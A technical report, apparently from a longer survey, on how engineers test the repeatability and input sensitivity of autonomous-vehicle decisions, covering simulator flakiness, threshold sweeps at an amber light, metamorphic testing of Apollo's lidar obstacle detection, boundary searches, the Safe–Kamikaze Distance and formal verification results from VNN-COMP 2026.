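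The recorded data differed between runs in all 220 scenarios, usually from the first few steps, so Osikowicz and colleagues mainly suspect the way CARLA sets up each scenario. The other 124 scenarios nevertheless produced the same violations in all ten runs. In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The two results are not directly comparable because the driving software and scenarios were different, but the MetaDrive result shows that simulated drives can be highly repeatable.

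Osikowicz and colleagues suggest checking a simulator's repeatability with at least 30 scenarios and ten runs of each, which takes 25 hours if a run lasts five minutes. Ten runs will often miss rare variation. If a scenario ends differently in 5 per cent of runs, there is a 60 per cent chance that all ten runs will end the same way.

Other simulators and vehicles show similar variation. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) found that flaky tests were common across five setups. According to *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026), between 4 and 74 per cent of tests in that study were flaky, depending on the setup and the definition of flakiness. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), 30 identical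 runs differed even without simulated sensor noise. The causes included the timing of the simulator's tasks and the vehicle's own motion controller, which used a non-deterministic solver.

Valle and colleagues tested a simulated mobile robot and a program that assigns lifts to passengers. They removed parts of each failing test, then ran the shortened test repeatedly to check statistically whether the failure remained. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably because they allowed less unrelated variation.

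*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes running each test in two simulators and favouring failures that occur in both. This helps engineers find driving faults that do not depend on one simulator's quirks. It is less suitable for testing repeatability because it steers the search away from inconsistent results.

### Replay, simulation and physical trials

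An open-loop replay feeds the software the same recorded data whatever it decides, whereas in a closed loop each decision affects the next input. A short delay can therefore make two closed-loop runs diverge within seconds, as with the vehicle that reached a crossing 0.2 s late. Once the inputs differ, different decisions are not evidence that the decision function lacks repeatability.

| Method | What it can establish | Main limitation |
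|---|---|---|
| Open-loop replay | Whether the same data and state produce the same decision | Cannot show what would have happened after a different decision |
| Closed-loop simulation | How far small differences grow, and how often they end in a simulated accident | Variation may come from the simulator |
| Physical trials | Whether real sensors, wiring and brakes cause problems that the simulator lacks | Inputs never repeat exactly |

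Huai and colleagues compared open-loop replay with closed-loop reruns for 658 simulated collisions. Each of the nine closed-loop reruns reproduced 564 to 598 collisions, and only 471 collisions occurred in every rerun. In one scenario, Apollo waited safely behind a car at a red light in 16 of 20 runs, but in the other four it pulled alongside, cut in front and hit the car. Open-loop replay of the planner's inputs reproduced the faulty planned path for all 658 collisions.

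Apollo's planner was repeatable, but the complete system was not, because its modules run at their own pace and the planner received different data in each run. A developer who tested only the planner could report perfect repeatability for a car that crashes in some runs of a scenario and not in others. To test the whole decision function, engineers have to replay the raw sensor data with every module running.

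Even a complete replay is hard to interpret after the first mismatch. If the software brakes where it originally continued, the recorded images still show the car driving on. The software then receives images that contradict its own braking, which would never happen on the road.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart in a virtual environment and on rollers in a laboratory (*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, 2020). Virtual tests can be very repeatable, but the team's simulator could process only about 57 seconds of data a minute, and its timing changed from test to test. The team therefore could not assume that a software update was the cause when results changed after it.

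The laboratory tests exposed faults that the virtual tests had missed. The cart's image software often mistook a panel with a picture of a car on it for a bed, and a single braking signal always brought the cart to a complete stop. The cart also sometimes braked for an object at a fixed, safe distance, because its distance estimates varied from one camera frame to the next. The camera's data may have varied even though the scene was the same each time, so only a replay of the recorded frames could show whether the software would give the same answer to the same data.

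## How sensitivity to small input changes is tested

Engineers test sensitivity by changing an input slightly and checking whether the decision changes more than it should. They first need to know what counts as a slight change for the sensor and conditions being tested.

### Choosing the size of the change

The best guide is the sensor's measured error. Engineers can place a target at a known distance, take thousands of range readings and calculate their standard deviation, a measure of spread. If it is 0.5 m and the errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, 99.7 per cent of readings will fall within 1.5 m of the true distance. At ten readings a second, the car would still get a larger error about every 37 seconds, and an error of more than 2 m, or four standard deviations, about every 26 minutes. The declaration for the amber signal covered readings from 50.5 to 54.5 m, which allowed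 for an error of 2 m, so it would suit this sensor.

The measurements have to cover the whole operational design domain. If the car may drive in heavy rain, engineers need to measure the sensor's error in heavy rain, which can be much larger than on a dry day. They also need to test constant errors. A slightly tilted sensor shifts every reading in the same direction, so averaging many readings does not remove the error.

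The design domain also limits which situations are worth testing. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) fits its test scenarios to data from human drivers and excludes any where a collision is unavoidable or the car would have to exceed its physical limits. This is fair, but it could hide cases where the car is in a dilemma zone, meaning that neither stopping nor continuing is safe. A car may be in that zone only because it approached the signal too fast. Engineers can leave such cases out of a sensitivity test, but they should still count how often the car gets into them.

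### A threshold sweep at the amber signal

The simplest test varies one input and keeps everything else the same. For the car approaching a 4 s amber light at 15 m/s, stopping is safe from 45 m and continuing is safe up to 60 m. Engineers start each run when the light turns amber, before the car has begun to brake, and vary the car's distance from the light from 40 to 65 m in steps of 0.1 m. With a threshold of 52.5 m, the car should continue in the first 125 runs and stop in the other 126, so its decision should change only once as the distance increases. If the decision function were built like a hash, with unrelated outputs for nearly identical inputs, the decision would change about 125 times.

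Repeated halving would locate a switch to within 0.1 m in about ten runs, instead of the 251 in the full sweep. But it finds only one switch, and the full sweep is meant to reveal any others.

Engineers then repeat the sweep with 100 runs at each distance, adding a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m to each range reading. They plot the share of runs in which the car stops, which should give a smooth S-shaped curve. The table gives expected values for two possible thresholds.

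| True distance | Stops with a 46 m threshold | Stops with a 52.5 m threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 44 m | 0.003% | Practically none |
| 45 m | 2.3% | Practically none |
| 46 m | 50% | Practically none |
| 47 m | 97.7% | Practically none |
| 51.5 m | Practically all | 2.3% |
| 52.5 m | Practically all | 50% |
| 53.5 m | Practically all | 97.7% |

The car needs at least 45 m to stop safely. With a threshold of 46 m, a car just inside 45 m would still commit to stopping in about 2.3 per cent of cases. Most of these mistakes would be minor. A car that starts braking at 3 m/s² from 44.9 m ends up 10 cm past the line, and larger overshoots are much rarer. Moving the threshold to 52.5 m would prevent nearly all these mistakes. The reading would then have to be wrong by 7.5 m, or 15 standard deviations, which normally distributed noise would practically never produce. A real sensor is far more likely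 to make an error that large for another reason, such as a reflection from another vehicle, and engineers have to test for that separately.

A hundred runs at each distance may be too few near the limits of safety. If the true share of wrong stops is 2.3 per cent, there is a 10 per cent chance that 100 runs will include none. With 300 runs, the chance falls to 0.1 per cent.

The noisy runs can also reveal faults that the first sweep misses. Suppose a programming error makes the car continue whenever the reading is between 56.02 and 56.06 m. The first sweep tests 56.0 and 56.1 m, so it misses the fault. With noise, about 3 per cent of readings at 56.0 m fall in the faulty range, and 100 runs have a 96 per cent chance of producing at least one such reading.

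Engineers should feed the altered readings directly into the decision function where they can, because a simulator's own variation would blur the curve. If the system uses hysteresis, they also need to sweep the input in both directions. The delivery drone, for example, should suspend its landing at 12 m/s as the wind rises and try again at 10 m/s as it falls, so a sweep in one direction would find only one threshold.

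### Declared thresholds and unexplained jumps

A sweep needs pass criteria that allow the declared switch but no others. For the amber signal, a regulator could set four:

- Location: without noise, the decision switches within one step (0.1 m) of the declared threshold.
- Number: it switches only once. With noise, the share of stops never falls as the distance grows, apart from small dips that chance can explain.
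- Width: the band in which the car stops in 1 to 99 per cent of runs is no wider than the sensor noise predicts, which here is 2.3 m.
- Safety: both stopping and continuing are safe throughout that band.

The next table applies the criteria to three cars. The third has the correct threshold, but a fault makes it continue at readings from 56.0 to 56.4 m.

| Criterion | Threshold at 46 m | Threshold at 52.5 m | Threshold at 52.5 m, with the fault |
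|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Pass, if declared | Pass | Fail: undeclared switches near 56.0 and 56.4 m |
| Number of switches | Pass: 1 | Pass: 1 | Fail: 3 |
| Width of the band | Pass: 2.3 m | Pass: 2.3 m | Fail: a second uncertain band around 56 m |
| Safety of both choices | Fail: the band runs from 44.8 to 47.2 m | Pass: 51.3 to 53.7 m | Pass |

The third car does nothing dangerous in this test, because continuing from 56 m is safe. It should still fail, because nobody can explain the extra switches and the same fault might cause a wrong decision at another speed or on a wet road.

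The width criterion can expose variation that does not come from the sensor. If the band is 5 m wide instead of 2.3 m, the car's decision may also depend on a random number or on the timing of its tasks. A narrower band is usually harmless. For instance, averaging four independent readings halves the noise and therefore the width.

### Changing several inputs at once

A car can pass the sweep at 15 m/s and still be unsafe at another speed. At 17 m/s, with the same reaction time and braking, it needs at least 56.7 m to stop safely. If its threshold stays at 52.5 m, it will try to stop from 54 m and fail. Engineers could find this fault by repeating the sweep at several speeds and checking whether the threshold changes as the designer intended.

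In *Ships traffic encounter scenarios generation using sampling and clustering techniques*, Bolbot, Gkerekos and Theotokatos (2021) designed tests for a small autonomous cargo ship by varying 18 quantities, including the positions, speeds and directions of the ship, a sailing boat and a high-speed craft, as well as the wind, waves and current. A complete grid with ten values for each quantity would require 10¹⁸ runs, so they used 10,000 combinations from a Sobol sequence, which spreads points more evenly than random draws do.

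They then kept only the hazardous encounters, in which two vessels were less than a nautical mile apart and would come dangerously close within ten minutes. A computer grouped these by type of risk, and the encounter nearest the average of each group became a test case. The cases included possible collisions with the sailing boat, with the high-speed craft and with both. Unlike recorded traffic, the method can produce encounters that have never happened. It also covers small craft, which may be missing from the records because they need not carry tracking equipment.

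10,000 points are very few in 18 dimensions, since a grid with that many points would have fewer than two values for each quantity. The selection also depends on the chosen safety distances and risk measures, and Bolbot and colleagues say there is no agreed standard for these. A test case from the middle of a group may be far from any point where the ship's decision changes. To test sensitivity, engineers would still have to change each encounter slightly and look for a sudden change in the ship's response.

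### Testing without knowing the right answer

Engineers know the right decision at each distance in the amber test, but they may not have a complete list of what the car should detect or do in a street scene with dozens of objects. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by checking a relation between the outputs of two runs. For example, a car that stops for an amber signal at one distance should also stop when it is further away, whatever the threshold distance is.

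In 2018, testers applied the method to the part of Baidu's Apollo software that finds obstacles in data from a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. They took 1,000 frames of recorded driving data, most with more than 100,000 points, and added a few random points outside the area where the car could drive. Such points, which could come from dust or an insect, should not make any obstacle on the road disappear.

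| Points added | Frames in which Apollo then found fewer obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% |

In one frame, ten extra points made the software miss a pedestrian, and Apollo's developers confirmed the error. The true rates may have been higher, because the testers compared only the number of obstacles and would not have noticed if one real obstacle vanished and a false one appeared. But they did not test the component that tracks obstacles from frame to frame, which might have made up for a miss in a single frame.

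A relation can be useful even if it is not quite right. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland rotated the surroundings of a simulated drone and expected it to behave the same way. In some orientations the drone had trouble landing because the researchers had rotated everything except the sun, so a shadow fell on the landing pad. The scenes were not equivalent, but the test still exposed a real weakness in the drone's vision system. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) similarly argues that breaking an incompletely specified relation may still indicate a fault. It also describes Decictor, a tool that makes minor changes to a driving scene without changing the best route, then checks whether the car departs from that route.

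Writing relations by hand takes time, so *AutoMT* (2025) uses language models to help generate them. In tests of six driving systems, its altered scenes led to violations more often than those of other methods in nearly all settings, by up to 20.55 per cent. However, relations written by people produced valid test scenes slightly more often. Some of AutoMT's changes, such as extreme weather, are large, so its violation rate does not measure sensitivity to small changes.

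Metamorphic testing can't detect a mistake that occurs in both runs. If the software misses a pedestrian both before and after the input is changed, its outputs agree and it passes the test. The two Waymo cars that hit the same towed pickup made the same wrong prediction, so comparing them would not have revealed the error.

### Searching for the boundary

Most changes to a scene do not affect the decision, so engineers can save time by concentrating on places where the decision switches. An adaptive search uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones. The algorithm in *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) divides the possible scenarios into blocks and gives extra weight to blocks that contain both safe and hazardous scenarios. It searches widely at first to avoid settling too early on one area, then samples more near the boundaries between safe and hazardous scenarios.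 *ScenePilot* (2026) looks for scenes that a car could physically handle but that its driving software gets wrong.

Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, measured where seven driving programs switch between going and stopping in the simulator CARLA. In one test, the car had to pass between two parked cars. They narrowed the gap in 12 steps from 3.64 m to zero, with three runs at each width. The car was 1.84 m wide, and they counted any gap under 2.30 m as blocked, to allow for mirrors and clearance. They fitted a curve to the share of runs in which the program tried to pass, and set the program's threshold at the width where the curve crossed 50 per cent.

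Each program had 12 runs at blocked widths. Two machine-learning programs, TF++ and TFv6, and a rule-based program stopped every time. Two others, SimLingo and BridgeDrive, hit the parked cars every time. BridgeDrive tried to pass at every width, so it had no threshold and would have satisfied any limit on sensitivity to the width of the gap. A sensitivity test must therefore also check that the decision changes where it should.

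CARLA's usual driving score, which multiplies progress along the route by a penalty for collisions and other violations, did not penalise pushing through enough. On the blocked widths, SimLingo averaged 52.2 points for pushing through, while the three programs that always stopped averaged 37.8 to 40.6. Bulat and colleagues therefore proposed averaging the share of clean passes when the way is open and the share of stops when it is blocked. A program that always stops gets 0.5. Across the tests that included blocked cases, the rule-based program scored 0.74 and the best learned one 0.60. Programs that reliably stopped at a blocked gap still rarely waited for a safe gap in oncoming traffic, so a good result on one go/no-go decision is little evidence of a good result on another.

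With only three runs at each width, the measured thresholds are approximate. If a program tries to pass half the time at a given width, all three runs will have the same outcome one time in four. An adaptive search could add runs at the widths where the outcomes differ. But it may miss a small, isolated region of wrong decisions far from the boundaries it has found, such as the fault at 56 m in the amber test.

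### How close a safe crossing is to a collision

*An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars* (Cai Huang and Kurniawati, 2021) proposes the Safe–Kamikaze Distance to measure how easily an ordinary situation could turn into an accident, which finding a boundary doesn't show. The method starts with a path that a pedestrian can take across the road without being hit. A planning program then looks for similar paths that end in a collision. The Safe–Kamikaze Distance is the average distance between the safe paths and the colliding ones. A larger value means that the pedestrian's path would have to change more before the car hit them.

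The distance between two paths is the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and neither turns back, the Fréchet distance is the length of the shortest leash that would let both reach the end.

Cai Huang and Kurniawati simulated a car travelling at 30 km/h and a pedestrian crossing at 2.5 m/s. They compared nine simple controllers that began to brake at different distances, from about 5 m to 11.4 m. The car needed about 9.9 m to stop. For each controller they used five safe paths and 100 colliding paths near each safe path. They did this first with safe paths from real pedestrians and then with computer-generated safe paths. The measure rose as the controllers braked earlier. The controller that braked latest hit the pedestrian in about 80 per cent of separate runs along the safe paths.

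They also tested a controller based on machine learning, which had no collisions in those runs. Its Safe–Kamikaze Distance was 2.31 with the computer-generated paths and 5.70 with the real ones, so the measure can distinguish between situations even when the collision rate is zero. But because the same controller scored more than twice as well with a different set of paths, scores for two controllers are comparable only if both are tested with the same pedestrian paths.

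The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that a safe path and a colliding path are no more than a small distance η apart:

probability ≤ (V + 2ηδ)/(V + δ²)

Here δ is the Safe–Kamikaze Distance and V is the variance of the distances between paths. This limit can be weak. The published confidence interval for the score of 2.31 implies a V of about 0.83, if the 500 pairs of paths were independent. For an η of 0.1, the probability could then be as high as 21 per cent. More samples would make the estimate of the average distance more precise but would not reduce V, although the paper suggests they would.

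Each simulation took less than 11 seconds, so an ordinary four-core computer could test a car in under 25 minutes, for instance after every software update. The University of York's *System-level verification*, guidance by the Australian project behind the measure, envisages a safety rating that buyers could use to compare cars. It argues that manufacturers can easily cheat on fixed tests once they know them. It also warns that the method is still at an early stage and calls for standard ways of generating the paths.

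The measure is useful alongside a threshold sweep because it reflects the consequences of a change. A car that switches abruptly between two safe choices can score well, and a car that brakes smoothly but too late will score badly.

### Proof

All these tests leave gaps between the cases that engineers try, but a proof can cover every input in a stated range. For the amber signal, a verification program could prove that the car never continues at a reading of 54.5 m or more and never stops at a reading below 50.5 m. This would rule out any breach of those limits, even one confined to a very narrow range of readings.

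Proofs about neural networks are harder because many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. Once it is settled which case applies to each unit, the network is a set of linear equations. But a network with 300 of these units has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth limited early verifiers.

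*Reluplex* (2017) made the first major advance on a safety-critical example, a prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each of the prototype's 45 networks had 300 ReLU units, five inputs describing the two aircraft, and five outputs, one for each possible piece of advice. Reluplex split a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and many units never needed splitting. It could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier methods.

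The original proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 questions about these networks within a limit of 116 seconds each. They proved 139 of the required properties and found counterexamples to the other 47. A counterexample is a specific input for which the network violates the required property, so engineers can replay it and look for the cause.

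The competition also included 50 questions about whether ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, meaning that an output never reverses direction as an input rises. Four programs found a counterexample to every one. Engineers therefore can't assume that the advice switches only once, as they can with the decision to stop or go at an amber signal. The counterexamples don't make the networks dangerous, since the best advice may change back and forth as the other aircraft's position changes.

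### How large a network a verifier can handle

The competition's results show that size is only part of the difficulty. The table gives the results of the overall winner, α,β-CROWN.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
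| VGGNet16, a large image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two small vision transformers, which use attention | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Indoor object classifiers, with a moving camera | 0.5 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Three traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

VGGNet16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, yet the verifier settled every question about it. In some of those questions, only one pixel could change, which makes a proof much easier. The transformers were harder to verify even though each colour value could change by only one step out of 255.

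The traffic-sign result is the most worrying for road vehicles. The verifier proved none of the 45 properties and, for 36 of them, found a change that misled the network. The three networks used simplified arithmetic to save energy and, judging by their designers' description, were not trained to resist such changes. Better networks might therefore do well. Some of the permitted changes were also larger than ordinary sensor noise.

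For the indoor classifiers, by contrast, the camera was permitted to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by about 0.00025 degrees. A camera on a moving vehicle shakes far more, so these 93 proofs would not cover normal driving.

Proofs can also take too long. Before the competition, the designers of one set of problems ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 images, using networks trained to be easy to verify. It failed to finish within 1,000 seconds per image on 5 per cent of them, and on 14 per cent for the worst network. Such delays are acceptable before certification but too long for a check that must finish before a car brakes.

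Verifiers can make mistakes too. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. A program called ACT reported proving all 200 properties of the transformers, 77 more than the winner, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other problems. The designers of the transformer problems warn that their set may not reveal false proofs, because they removed most cases with counterexamples. A certifier should therefore want a second, independent verifier to confirm an important proof. Ladner and colleagues eventually want to require verifiers to produce proofs that other programs can check.

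Many verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, but the chip that runs it rounds every result, so an input very close to a threshold may be a counterexample on one chip and not on another. The competition organisers dealt with this by fixing the software version and recording separately any counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001. A proof for an aircraft or a car would have to allow for the rounding on the vehicle's own computer.

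### From single images to the whole design domain

The proofs about ACAS Xu can cover a large part of its domain because the networks have only five inputs. A proof about an image covers only small changes to that image. If the image has 3,072 colour values and each may change by one step in either direction, the proof covers about one part in 10⁵⁹³² of all possible images. Nearly all possible images are noise that no camera would record, so this fraction greatly understates the coverage of real scenes. Nobody knows how to calculate the true figure, because nobody can list every real street scene.

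Sampling can give a partial answer. Suppose engineers draw 3,000 camera frames at random from the car's design domain and prove for each one that sensor noise can't change the decision. They can then be 95 per cent confident that the proof would fail for fewer than about 0.1 per cent of such frames. The frames must be independent, so 3,000 consecutive frames from one drive would not support this conclusion. The sample must also include enough rain, darkness and unusual objects, because the result doesn't apply to conditions missing from the sample.

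Engineers can get stronger results by testing the parts of the decision function separately. The software that chooses between stopping and continuing may have only a few inputs, such as distance, speed and the colour of the signal, so engineers can prove how it behaves for every combination of them, including where each threshold lies. For the network that processes the camera images, they must rely on local proofs, metamorphic tests and searches for failures. They also need to test the complete system, because the network can still send a wrong distance to the decision software.
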